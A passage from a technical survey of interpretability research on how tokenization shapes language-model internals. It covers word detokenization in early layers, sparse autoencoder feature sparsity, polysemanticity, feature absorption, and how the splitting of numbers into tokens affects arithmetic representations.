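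Words with more pieces take more layers to rebuild, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Copying the whole residual stream at the last piece closes 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions in layer 2 with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words.

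Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers needed depended on how the model represents position. GPT-2 and other models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10 layers to close 80 percent of the gap for two-piece words. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training text, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80 percent at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, although size didn't separate the two groups overall. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding piece in one step, but they haven't tested this.

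Because the model rebuilds words so early, a simple probe can detect whether it has succeeded. The researchers compared the splits in the top and bottom fifths by canonicity, using the difference between the two groups' average layer 2 vectors as a direction. A new word's position along this direction predicts whether the model rebuilds it successfully. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle three fifths makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

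### Reading detokenization from the weights

Patching requires the researcher to choose inputs. Kamoda and colleagues instead examined the weights of the first attention layer in the smallest GPT-2, without running the model. The vector at position $i$ starts as the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$, divided by a scaling factor $\sigma_i$. Up to a constant, the attention score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ in one head is

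$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\,x_j^\top, \qquad x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^\top / (\sigma_i \sigma_j)$, depends on the positions only through the scaling, so it measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for pairs from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In head 7, the token that scores highest for "iens" is "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". High scores in this head tended to go to pairs that are frequent in real text, with an average AUROC of 0.88. Head 1 mostly gives high scores to a token paired with itself.

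Two other terms depend on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. So the weights alone explain why "iens" attends to a "sap" just before it. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain how the head avoids doing the same for words that are already whole. The first layer may also contribute little. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3 percent of the gap, and the share didn't reach 80 percent until layer 7.

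### Rebuilding words from single characters

The hardest case is a text split entirely into characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave such input to models trained on ordinary word pieces. At every character and layer, they compared the vector with the embedding table and listed the five closest tokens. Their recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. The best layer's score ranged from 51 to 97 percent, depending on the model and the questions. The results for one set of school science questions were:

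| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Change with characters (points) | Recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |

Qwen has the lowest recovery score and the smallest loss of accuracy, so the score doesn't predict accuracy loss across model families. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, however, larger models recover more words in early layers and lose less accuracy.

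Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the recovered words by removing each word's direction from the vectors at its characters, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal started in an early layer but hardly at all when it started in a late one, so later layers apparently no longer need the words in this form. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy.

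They also blocked attention between characters of the same word. Doing this in the early layers lowered both recovery and accuracy. In one example, they asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and "Rome", "Berlin" and "Madrid" became plausible answers. The model still produced capitals, so the intervention had removed only the identity of the country.

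### How well models tolerate unusual splits

In *Broken Tokens*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this tolerance on 20 English benchmarks, using instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance when the text was split at random and 90.8 percent when it was split into characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7 and 79.4 percent, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct only 73.1 and 62.0 percent. Finer splits sometimes helped. Splitting text into characters raised Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent at counting letters and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent at matching code to a description.

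Models without instruction tuning respond to character-level text with garbled output such as "I aam glade tio hear", but Zheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning isn't what teaches a model to rebuild words. When they asked Llama 3.1 to repeat an oddly split word, the base model succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the tuned one 92.0 percent. Neither did much better than chance at telling an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Both versions apparently process the input as badly spelled text. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. Good performance on an unusual split therefore depends on more than detokenization, and bad output doesn't show that detokenization failed.

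Models also tolerate unusual splits less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models with random splits in 27 languages. Average performance fell by 23.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

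### Which positions and layers to read

Someone studying a split word will usually want to read the vector at its last piece. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which uses probes to find word identity and grammatical form, does this for every split word and cites the studies from 2024 as the reason. Earlier positions are harder to interpret because they may represent something misleading, such as an unrelated word, before the word is complete. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) study the name "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into L/ay/la. They could read "Lay" at the second piece after one layer, and "Layla" at the last piece by the fifth layer.

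Detokenization also takes up part of the network. Neurons that detect combinations of pieces are often polysemantic, which makes the early layers harder to interpret. A vocabulary of whole words would remove much of this work, especially in languages that tokenizers split heavily. Mehta and colleagues calculate that Qwen3 needs about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same content in English. But some of the work would remain even with whole-word tokens, because phrases such as "Neil Young" and "break a leg" have meanings that their separate words don't supply. Feucht and colleagues found that the sequences they recovered from Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, were more often phrases and chunks of code than split words.

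Rebuilding words from their pieces is one of the better-understood things that language models do. In the models that Busigin and Pinter tested, it happens mostly in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers, and researchers can name the components involved and predict from an early layer whether it will succeed. When it succeeds, the vector at the word's last piece ends up close to the vector for the whole word. Features found at that position in later layers should then depend much less on where the tokenizer split the word, so the choice of tokenizer may matter most for interpreting the early layers.

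The main gap in this evidence concerns words that tokenizers split in normal use. Measuring canonicity requires a whole-word vector for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter could study only common words that they had split themselves, in models of up to 7.1 billion parameters. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such vector. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, and more than a fifth of them could not be read from any layer.

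## How token size affects feature sparsity and polysemanticity in text models

Many sparse autoencoder features, even in a model's middle layers, just indicate which token the model is processing. These features count towards L0, so tokenization affects measured sparsity whether or not it affects superposition.

### Features that report the current token

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm compared the residual stream vector at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with the vectors the same model produces for single tokens without context. In every model and layer they tested, the prompt's vector closely resembled that of some single token, and the prompt's own last token was often among the best matches. The training text strengthens the effect because some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder can reduce its error quickly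 by learning the common ones.

In a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, 76 percent of the layer 8 features activated on at least one token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that almost 70 percent of features in such autoencoders reconstruct common token pairs, well above their estimate for single tokens.

Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

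$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} + T_t,$$

where $T_t$ is the table's row for the current token $t$. At the word "bank", the table supplies a standard vector for "bank", and the dictionary entries only have to describe what the context has added, such as a river.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the new autoencoders reconstructed the activations equally well with about 25 percent fewer active entries. Across the layers tested, they reached the ordinary version's final quality 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5 percent of their entries activated on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 entries per autoencoder, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantic patterns), the average score for TopK autoencoders rose from 1.7 to 3.0. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge that this sample is small. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the activations in layer 12 with the reconstruction raised the model's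 loss by 4.5 percent with the table and 7.6 percent without it.

The L0 is lower partly because it doesn't count the table's row. That row adds only one vector to 30 active entries, but it fits one token exactly, and an ordinary autoencoder would have to combine several entries to produce it. The table also triples the size of the GPT-2 autoencoders, and a longer post on *Tokenized SAEs* reports that between 10 and 50 percent of their dictionary entries never activate.

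A comparison of tokenizers would have to allow for this. A byte-level model's table would have 256 rows, which would cover letters but not common words, so word features would stay in the dictionary and raise its L0. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to short token sequences, which would make the comparison fairer.

### How common single-token features are, and what they do

A stricter definition gives far fewer single-token features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* applies three tests to the 20 tokens that activate an entry most strongly. The second-highest activation must be at least 30 percent below the highest, at least 60 percent of the 20 tokens must be the same word, and that word must start with a space, which excludes most fragments. Only 364 of the 294,912 entries for GPT-2 Small pass all three tests, but 4,227 pass without the space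 requirement. So more than nine in ten of the entries that pass the first two tests respond to word fragments, punctuation and similar tokens, which a new tokenizer would be most likely to change.

Most of the 364 entries are in layer 0. About 87 percent of the entries in that layer's dictionary have no close match in layer 1, compared with 16 percent between layers 1 and 2. In the Gemma models, single-token entries are spread over the first five layers. Their share of one layer's dictionary falls as models grow, from 0.47 percent in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Those two models have the same tokenizer, so someone comparing tokenizers across models of different sizes could easily mistake an effect of model size for one of token size.

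In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the directions of single-token entries have an average cosine similarity of 0.103, which is 4.7 times the average for other entries. The clustering is still slight, since a similarity of 0.103 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

To test whether models use these features, the researchers subtracted one at a time from the residual stream and measured the change in the logit of the corresponding token. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, the logit fell significantly more than when they subtracted comparable features. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Removing an early feature affected the output less than removing a late one, but disturbed the layers in between about seven times as much.

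This test is narrow because it measures the logit for the same token coming next, and a word seldom follows itself. A single-token feature also tends to point towards its token's own embedding, so subtracting it could lower that logit almost automatically. The researchers checked for this with control features that were equally close to an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. The size of the effect also depended on the autoencoder. In the two Llama-based models with LlamaScope autoencoders, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of features, as if other features had made up for the loss. For Gemma 2 with Google DeepMind's autoencoders, the figure was 62 to 71 percent.

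Sparse autoencoders may favour surface patterns even when a model represents something deeper. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examines features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Such reasoning usually contains stock words like "first" and "therefore", and the pressure for sparsity can make a feature track these words rather than the reasoning, because the words are the simpler part of the pattern.

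### The argument that finer tokens cause more superposition

An older argument, which grew out of work from 2023, holds that small tokens force a model to mix more meanings in each neuron. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic. Other researchers trained sparse probes, which can read only a few neurons at a time, and found both monosemantic neurons and apparent superposition in language models. In the early layers, overlapping groups of neurons represented word combinations such as "social security", while some neurons in the middle layers seemed to represent a single feature.

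The argument has four premises:

1. Early layers have to represent frequent units that span several tokens, such as split words and set phrases.
2. These units outnumber the neurons available to represent them.
3. They rarely occur together, so letting them share neurons costs little.
4. Finer tokens create more of them.

If all four hold, a model with finer tokens should have more polysemantic neurons in its early layers.

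Research on detokenization supports the claim that early layers represent multi-token units, but it doesn't show that each unit needs its own detector. The roughly additive geometry of many models suggests that they build words like "unhappily" partly by adding reusable pieces. A model that does this needs fewer detectors than there are words.

The claim that units outnumber neurons is clearly true of a small model. Dooms and Wilhelm checked which features of a public GPT-2 Small autoencoder respond to any of 212,000 common token sequences. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, or one for every 69 of those sequences. The claim is less clearly true of large models. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons in all, although only a fraction of them are in the early layers. Even where units outnumber neurons, a neuron doesn't have to combine unrelated units. For example, a neuron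 that responds to a family of dog breeds covers many units but has one meaning.

There is good evidence that features for different words rarely activate together, since only one word can end at a given position. In GPT-2 Small, single-token features almost never do. But a word also shares its position with features for topic, grammar and language, which can interfere with it. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that this interference matters more for computing than for storage. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons, where the noise would be too great and correcting it would probably take too many resources. This is a belief, based partly on work with toy models, but if it is right, neurons wouldn't have to be polysemantic just because features can overlap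 in the residual stream with little interference.

The link between token size and the number of units follows fairly directly from byte-pair encoding. GPT-2's vocabulary comes from 50,000 merges, and without them the model would have to recognise each merged symbol as a sequence. With coarser tokens, the model still has to recognise some sequences, because phrases span several tokens, as Feucht and colleagues found with Llama 3.

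A large vocabulary also causes overlap. GPT-2 Small's embedding table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each, so the rows can't all be at right angles, and token vectors already overlap in the residual stream before the first layer runs. With finer tokens, the early layers have to compute vectors that a larger table would have supplied. The four premises therefore support at most a prediction about neurons in early layers, from which we can infer little about how much superposition the model contains overall.

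### How mixed neurons are

The argument also assumes that polysemantic neurons are common, which several studies from late 2026 dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first introduced the idea of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, but now says that no later part of the network reads that combination.

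Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how far into the weaker activations the researcher looks and on what counts as one job.

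In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its history shows how a detector for a fragment became a detector for a phrase's meaning.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few "expert" groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder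 features do.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases.

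That neuron is easy to interpret partly because "John" is a single token. In a byte-level model, the next prediction would be "J", which could also begin "James" or "Jerusalem", so a researcher would need other evidence that the neuron represents a name. The two Johns also share a word with different meanings, a pattern Ait Hou and Hwa found behind much apparent polysemanticity.

How sparse neurons look also depends on the measure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models and counted the neurons that each must keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. Results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models were:

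| Model | Share of neurons kept (%) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 37.9 | 14,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.5 | 286,000 |

The larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons on each token, but about twenty times as many neurons in total. Both models have the same tokenizer, so token size doesn't explain this large difference either. The count measures how many neurons are needed, not how many meanings each neuron has, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

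These findings weaken the superposition argument but do not settle it. The models that Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap examined all take word pieces as input, from vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. If the argument is right, such models should show less mixing, because their embedding tables perform much of the processing that neurons would otherwise do. Testing the argument would require the same audit on the early layers of matched models with small and large vocabularies.

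### What coarse tokens hide

Coarse tokens also have a disadvantage, which is that the model never sees the letters inside them. A model that receives "short" as one token has to infer its letters from how people use the word. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) measured how well this works by training probes on embedding tables to detect whether a token contains a given letter. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so the researchers matched the lengths of tokens with and without it. The probes were 84.0 percent accurate for GPT-J and 75.5 percent for GPT-2, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

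A small GPT model trained for the study reached 66.7 percent. It scored 80.4 percent on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 percent on those of seven or more. This fits the idea that coarser tokens hide more, but longer tokens also tend to be rarer, so the model may simply have had less training on them.

To find out where the knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano retrained the small model on altered text, once with byte-pair encoding and once with whole words as tokens. Probe accuracy, in percent, was:

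| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each vocabulary entry replaced by a fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Each letter replaced at random every time | 58.2 | 50.0 |

When tokens are whole words, the model can learn about spelling only because spelling correlates with meaning and grammar, as when past-tense verbs end in "ed". Replacing the words with fixed random strings removes that correlation but keeps the grammar of the sentences, and accuracy falls to chance.

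The 58.2 percent in the last row is more surprising, because the training text contains no spelling patterns. The information comes from the tokenizer. If the merge of b and c has a high priority, a token ending in b will seldom come before one starting with c, because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters. The model therefore learns something about the letters at the edges of tokens when it learns which tokens can follow which. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokenizer whose merge rules they wrote themselves. Accuracy fell from 62.4 to 50.1 percent when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroys the traces of the merges.

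### How a first-letter feature goes missing

An autoencoder's features can miss information about a word's spelling that the model has. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features for the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B. In one autoencoder for layer 3, entry 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It activates on most of them but not on " short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in the model's activations.

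Another entry, 1085, activates on "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of entry 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on " short" as entry 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Removing entry 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but removing everything in the entry except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

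Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the pressure for sparsity causes it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each present at strength 1. With a separate entry for each, L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty counts 2. One entry pointing midway between them, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, produces exactly the same sum:

| Entries used for " short" | L0 | L1 |
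|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" and "short" | 2 | 2 |
| A merged entry | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged entry reconstructs the word perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty if the general "starts with S" entry stays off. In a toy experiment with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. A low L0 can therefore mean that some features fail to activate where they should. Someone who looked only at the examples where entry 6510 activates would miss the cases where it should activate but doesn't.

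Tokenization creates many opportunities for absorption. The token " short" always starts with S, so a dictionary entry for the token can also represent its first letter, in place of a general "starts with S" feature. Per-token lookup tables might make this worse, because each row could include its token's first letter without adding to L0, and the dictionary might then have no entry for "starts with S" at all. With bytes, the letter is itself an input at the start of the word, before any feature for the whole word can absorb it. By the last byte, the model may have recognised "short", and an entry for the word could then absorb the letter. Finer tokens would therefore make spelling easier to find at the start of a word but would not eliminate absorption.

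Coarse tokens can also make features appear to have structure that they lack. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* examines whether features in protein models respond to amino acids that are close together. In ProtGPT2, which uses byte-pair encoding, features seemed to respond more to neighbours in the chain, but the effect reversed when the researchers controlled for token boundaries. Amino acids inside one token share one activation vector, so they automatically share all their features.

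### Shapes and whole sentences

Some features represent structure that doesn't match any text token. Researchers have found features in language models that recognise shapes drawn in text characters, such as a face made of punctuation marks. These shapes extend over several lines, but a tokenizer cuts each line from left to right and may merge a run of dashes or spaces into one token. No token contains an eye or a mouth, so the model has to combine information from distant positions. Such features evidently form even when the tokens fit them poorly, but the finding doesn't show whether finer tokens would make them cleaner or more common.

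At the other end of the scale, researchers have trained autoencoders on embeddings of whole sentences, where one vector stands for all the words. One has 131,072 entries and keeps 64 of them active for each sentence ($k = 64$), or about three per word piece in a sentence of 20 pieces. Since the designers chose that sparsity, it would be more useful to measure how much of the sentence the 64 entries recover, including details such as names, word order and spelling, which a short list of general topics could easily leave out.

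## How splitting numbers into tokens changes what a model represents

Numbers are a good test of what splitting does, because the same quantity can be one token or several and its meaning is clear. At the end of 347, a model should represent three hundreds, four tens and seven units, and a researcher can check for each of them, whereas it's hard to list everything the model should represent at the end of "northeastern". Addition problems also have exactly one right answer, so errors are easy to count.

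Developers have chosen different ways to split numbers into tokens. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, list PaLM, early Llama models and Qwen among those that give every digit its own token. Mistral and Gemma do the same. Newer Llama models, OLMo 2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Some older models have single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not all. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361, and Pythia-6.9B for every number up to 557.

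How numbers are split into tokens affects research tools as well as models. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) treats each three-digit number in a Llama 3-style model as one point in a network of attention links. To apply the same method to Gemma 4, which reads single digits, researchers would first have to merge the digits of each number.

### Varying the input and the output separately

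Baeumel and colleagues argue that tokenization is part of the training target. Because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their number tokens, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch. Each had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and its only task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. All the models shared a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens, made up of the numbers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding token. Models with digit tokens used only the number tokens from 0 to 9.

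With a shared vocabulary, the researchers could tokenize the question one way and the answer another. They also wrote every number backwards, units first, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This gives four versions of the same problem:

| Input | Output | Tokens the model receives | Tokens it has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 7 / 4 / 3 / + / 1 / 3 / 2 / = | 8, then 7, then 5 |
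| Digits | Whole numbers | 7 / 4 / 3 / + / 1 / 3 / 2 / = | 875 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 743 / + / 132 / = | 8, then 7, then 5 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 743 / + / 132 / = | 875 |

With digit outputs, the model only has to produce the 8 at the equals sign, which it gets by adding 7 and 1. It then receives the 8 as input and produces 7 from 4 and 3, then 5 from 3 and 2. With whole-number outputs, it has to work out all three digits at the equals sign and choose one token out of a thousand.

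Random guessing would get a three-digit answer right once in 1,000 tries whether the model outputs separate digits or a single whole-number token, but the training signal differs. With digit outputs, each digit has its own loss, so a model gets credit for a correct units digit even if the other digits are wrong. With whole-number outputs, if the answer is 875, a model that favours 874 gets no more credit than one that favours 123.

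The reversed order matters because of carries. In 347 + 285 = 632, the hundreds digit is 6 instead of 5 because the tens add up to more than 9. A model that writes the units first has already processed the digits that produce this carry when it reaches the hundreds, while a model that writes the hundreds first has to work out the carry before it writes the lower digits.

Baeumel and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds and 18 combinations of training settings, 720 models in all. The five best checkpoints for each version scored as follows on 500 unseen problems:

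| Input | Output | Whole answer correct (%) | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 | 85.7 | 92.2 | 96.4 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that output tokenization drives the differences, because in the training curves across seeds, models with the same output tokenization behaved alike whatever their input. Models with digits for both input and output learned quickly with every seed, while models with whole numbers for both often did not converge. The table supports the conclusion less clearly. The two mixed versions have nearly the same accuracy despite their different outputs, and only the version with whole numbers for both does much worse. The table also uses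 only the best checkpoints, which leaves out the failed runs. So whole-number outputs seem to make training less reliable, but in the best runs digit inputs made up for most of the lost accuracy.

### What the model has worked out at the equals sign

The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the residual stream at the equals sign. In the models with digit outputs, the probes could read only the units digit, which the model outputs next. Even in the last layer, their accuracy on the second digit was 11 percent with digit inputs and 12 percent with whole-number inputs, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. On the third digit, it was 10 percent with digit inputs and 18 percent with whole-number inputs. In the models with whole-number outputs, the probes could read all three digits by the last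 layer with either kind of input.

Models with whole numbers on both sides were the one partial exception. The linear probe read the units digit poorly, while a small nonlinear probe did much better. These models also made most of their mistakes on that digit.

The researchers call their explanation the minimal computation hypothesis: at each position, a model works out what the loss there demands and is under no direct pressure to work out more. They tested it by restoring the normal digit order, in which the first digit can depend on a carry from later ones. If the hypothesis is right, models with digit outputs should now represent something about the later digits, because they can't get the first one right otherwise. The last-layer probes became more accurate, as expected:

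| Input (all with digit outputs) | Second digit, reversed order (%) | Second digit, normal order (%) | Third digit, reversed order (%) | Third digit, normal order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11 | 29 | 10 | 13 |
| Whole numbers | 12 | 69 | 18 | 56 |

The second digit is easier to read than the third, which makes sense because a carry from the neighbouring column changes the first digit more often than a carry that starts two columns away.

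The claim that input tokenization hardly matters also has limits. Both rows come from models that have digit outputs and solve the task perfectly, but the second digit is far more readable with whole-number inputs. One possible reason is that a whole-number token puts all three digits of an operand in a single vector, which may make it easier to add several columns at once.

Someone looking for the answer at the equals sign would thus find all of it in the whole-number model but only a third of it in the digit model, although both add correctly. A sparse autoencoder would probably also need more active entries at that position in the whole-number model, where one vector has to represent three result digits that the digit model spreads over three positions. Published comparisons rarely account for differences in tokenization. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers on numerical reasoning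 from 2024 and 2025 and found that 11 mention how the models tokenize numbers, while 83 compare models with different schemes without saying so.

### Periodic features in number embeddings

Number tokens also have structure in the embedding table, before the model's later layers process them. From 0 to 999, parts of the embedding vectors rise and fall in waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A Fourier transform, which breaks a curve down into waves, shows each of these as a spike. A wave with period 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 follows the last digit.

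Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out how models can use such waves to add. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the vector for a number between 0 and 99 is roughly a combination of a straight line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a helix. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the final position, and MLPs there combine them into a helix for the sum.

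To test whether the model uses this shape, they replaced a number's activations with the fitted helix. This raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations. The helix did less well on multiplication and integer division, so it isn't the whole representation. They studied only single-token numbers, so a model that splits numbers into digits may represent 47 differently.

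A spike in the Fourier transform does not guarantee that the last digit is easy to read, however. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, prove this with an imaginary embedding that consists of a single number:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit of $n$ and the second on the digits before it. If $A$ is 5 and $B$ is 0.03, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a probe can separate them perfectly. If $B$ is 31 instead, the numbers that end in 7 are scattered from 35 to 3,104, mixed in with numbers that end in other digits. A linear probe can divide the number line into at most ten intervals, so its best accuracy in this case is about 11 percent, barely better than guessing.

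The spike has the same power in both cases because its power depends only on how far apart the average positions of the ten groups are, and $B$ shifts all ten averages equally. A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how widely the members of each group are spread, so a spike doesn't guarantee that the probe will succeed. A spike is still necessary, because without one the averages coincide and a linear probe can't do better than chance.

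This happens in real models too. Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, all with Llama 3's tokenizer. They scored probes for the last digit with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect:

| Network and training text | Kappa for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between documents | 29 |
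| Transformer, each number replaced by a random one | about 0 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network), ordinary text | about 0 |

All four have clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM's power at period 10 is larger than the transformer's. The same spikes appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the text, so a network can have them without having learned anything about arithmetic. The tokenizer is the same in every row, so it can't explain why the last digit is readable in some rows and not in others, which depends on both the surrounding text and the architecture.

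### Why long additions produce cleaner number features

The tokenizer mattered when Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer only on addition. They used two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, with two seeds each. In one task the operands had up to nine digits, and Llama 3's tokenizer splits such numbers into up to three tokens. All the models developed sharp spikes at the expected periods, and probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

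In the other task, every operand and sum was below 1,000, so each fitted into one token. The results depended on the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, accuracy on unseen problems suddenly jumped in one run and never rose above guessing in the other. Probes for the remainders stayed near chance.

Arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the tokenizer splits a nine-digit number $a$ into three tokens $a_2, a_1, a_0$, each between 0 and 999, and does the same for $b$ and for their sum $c$. Then every token of the answer satisfies

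$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

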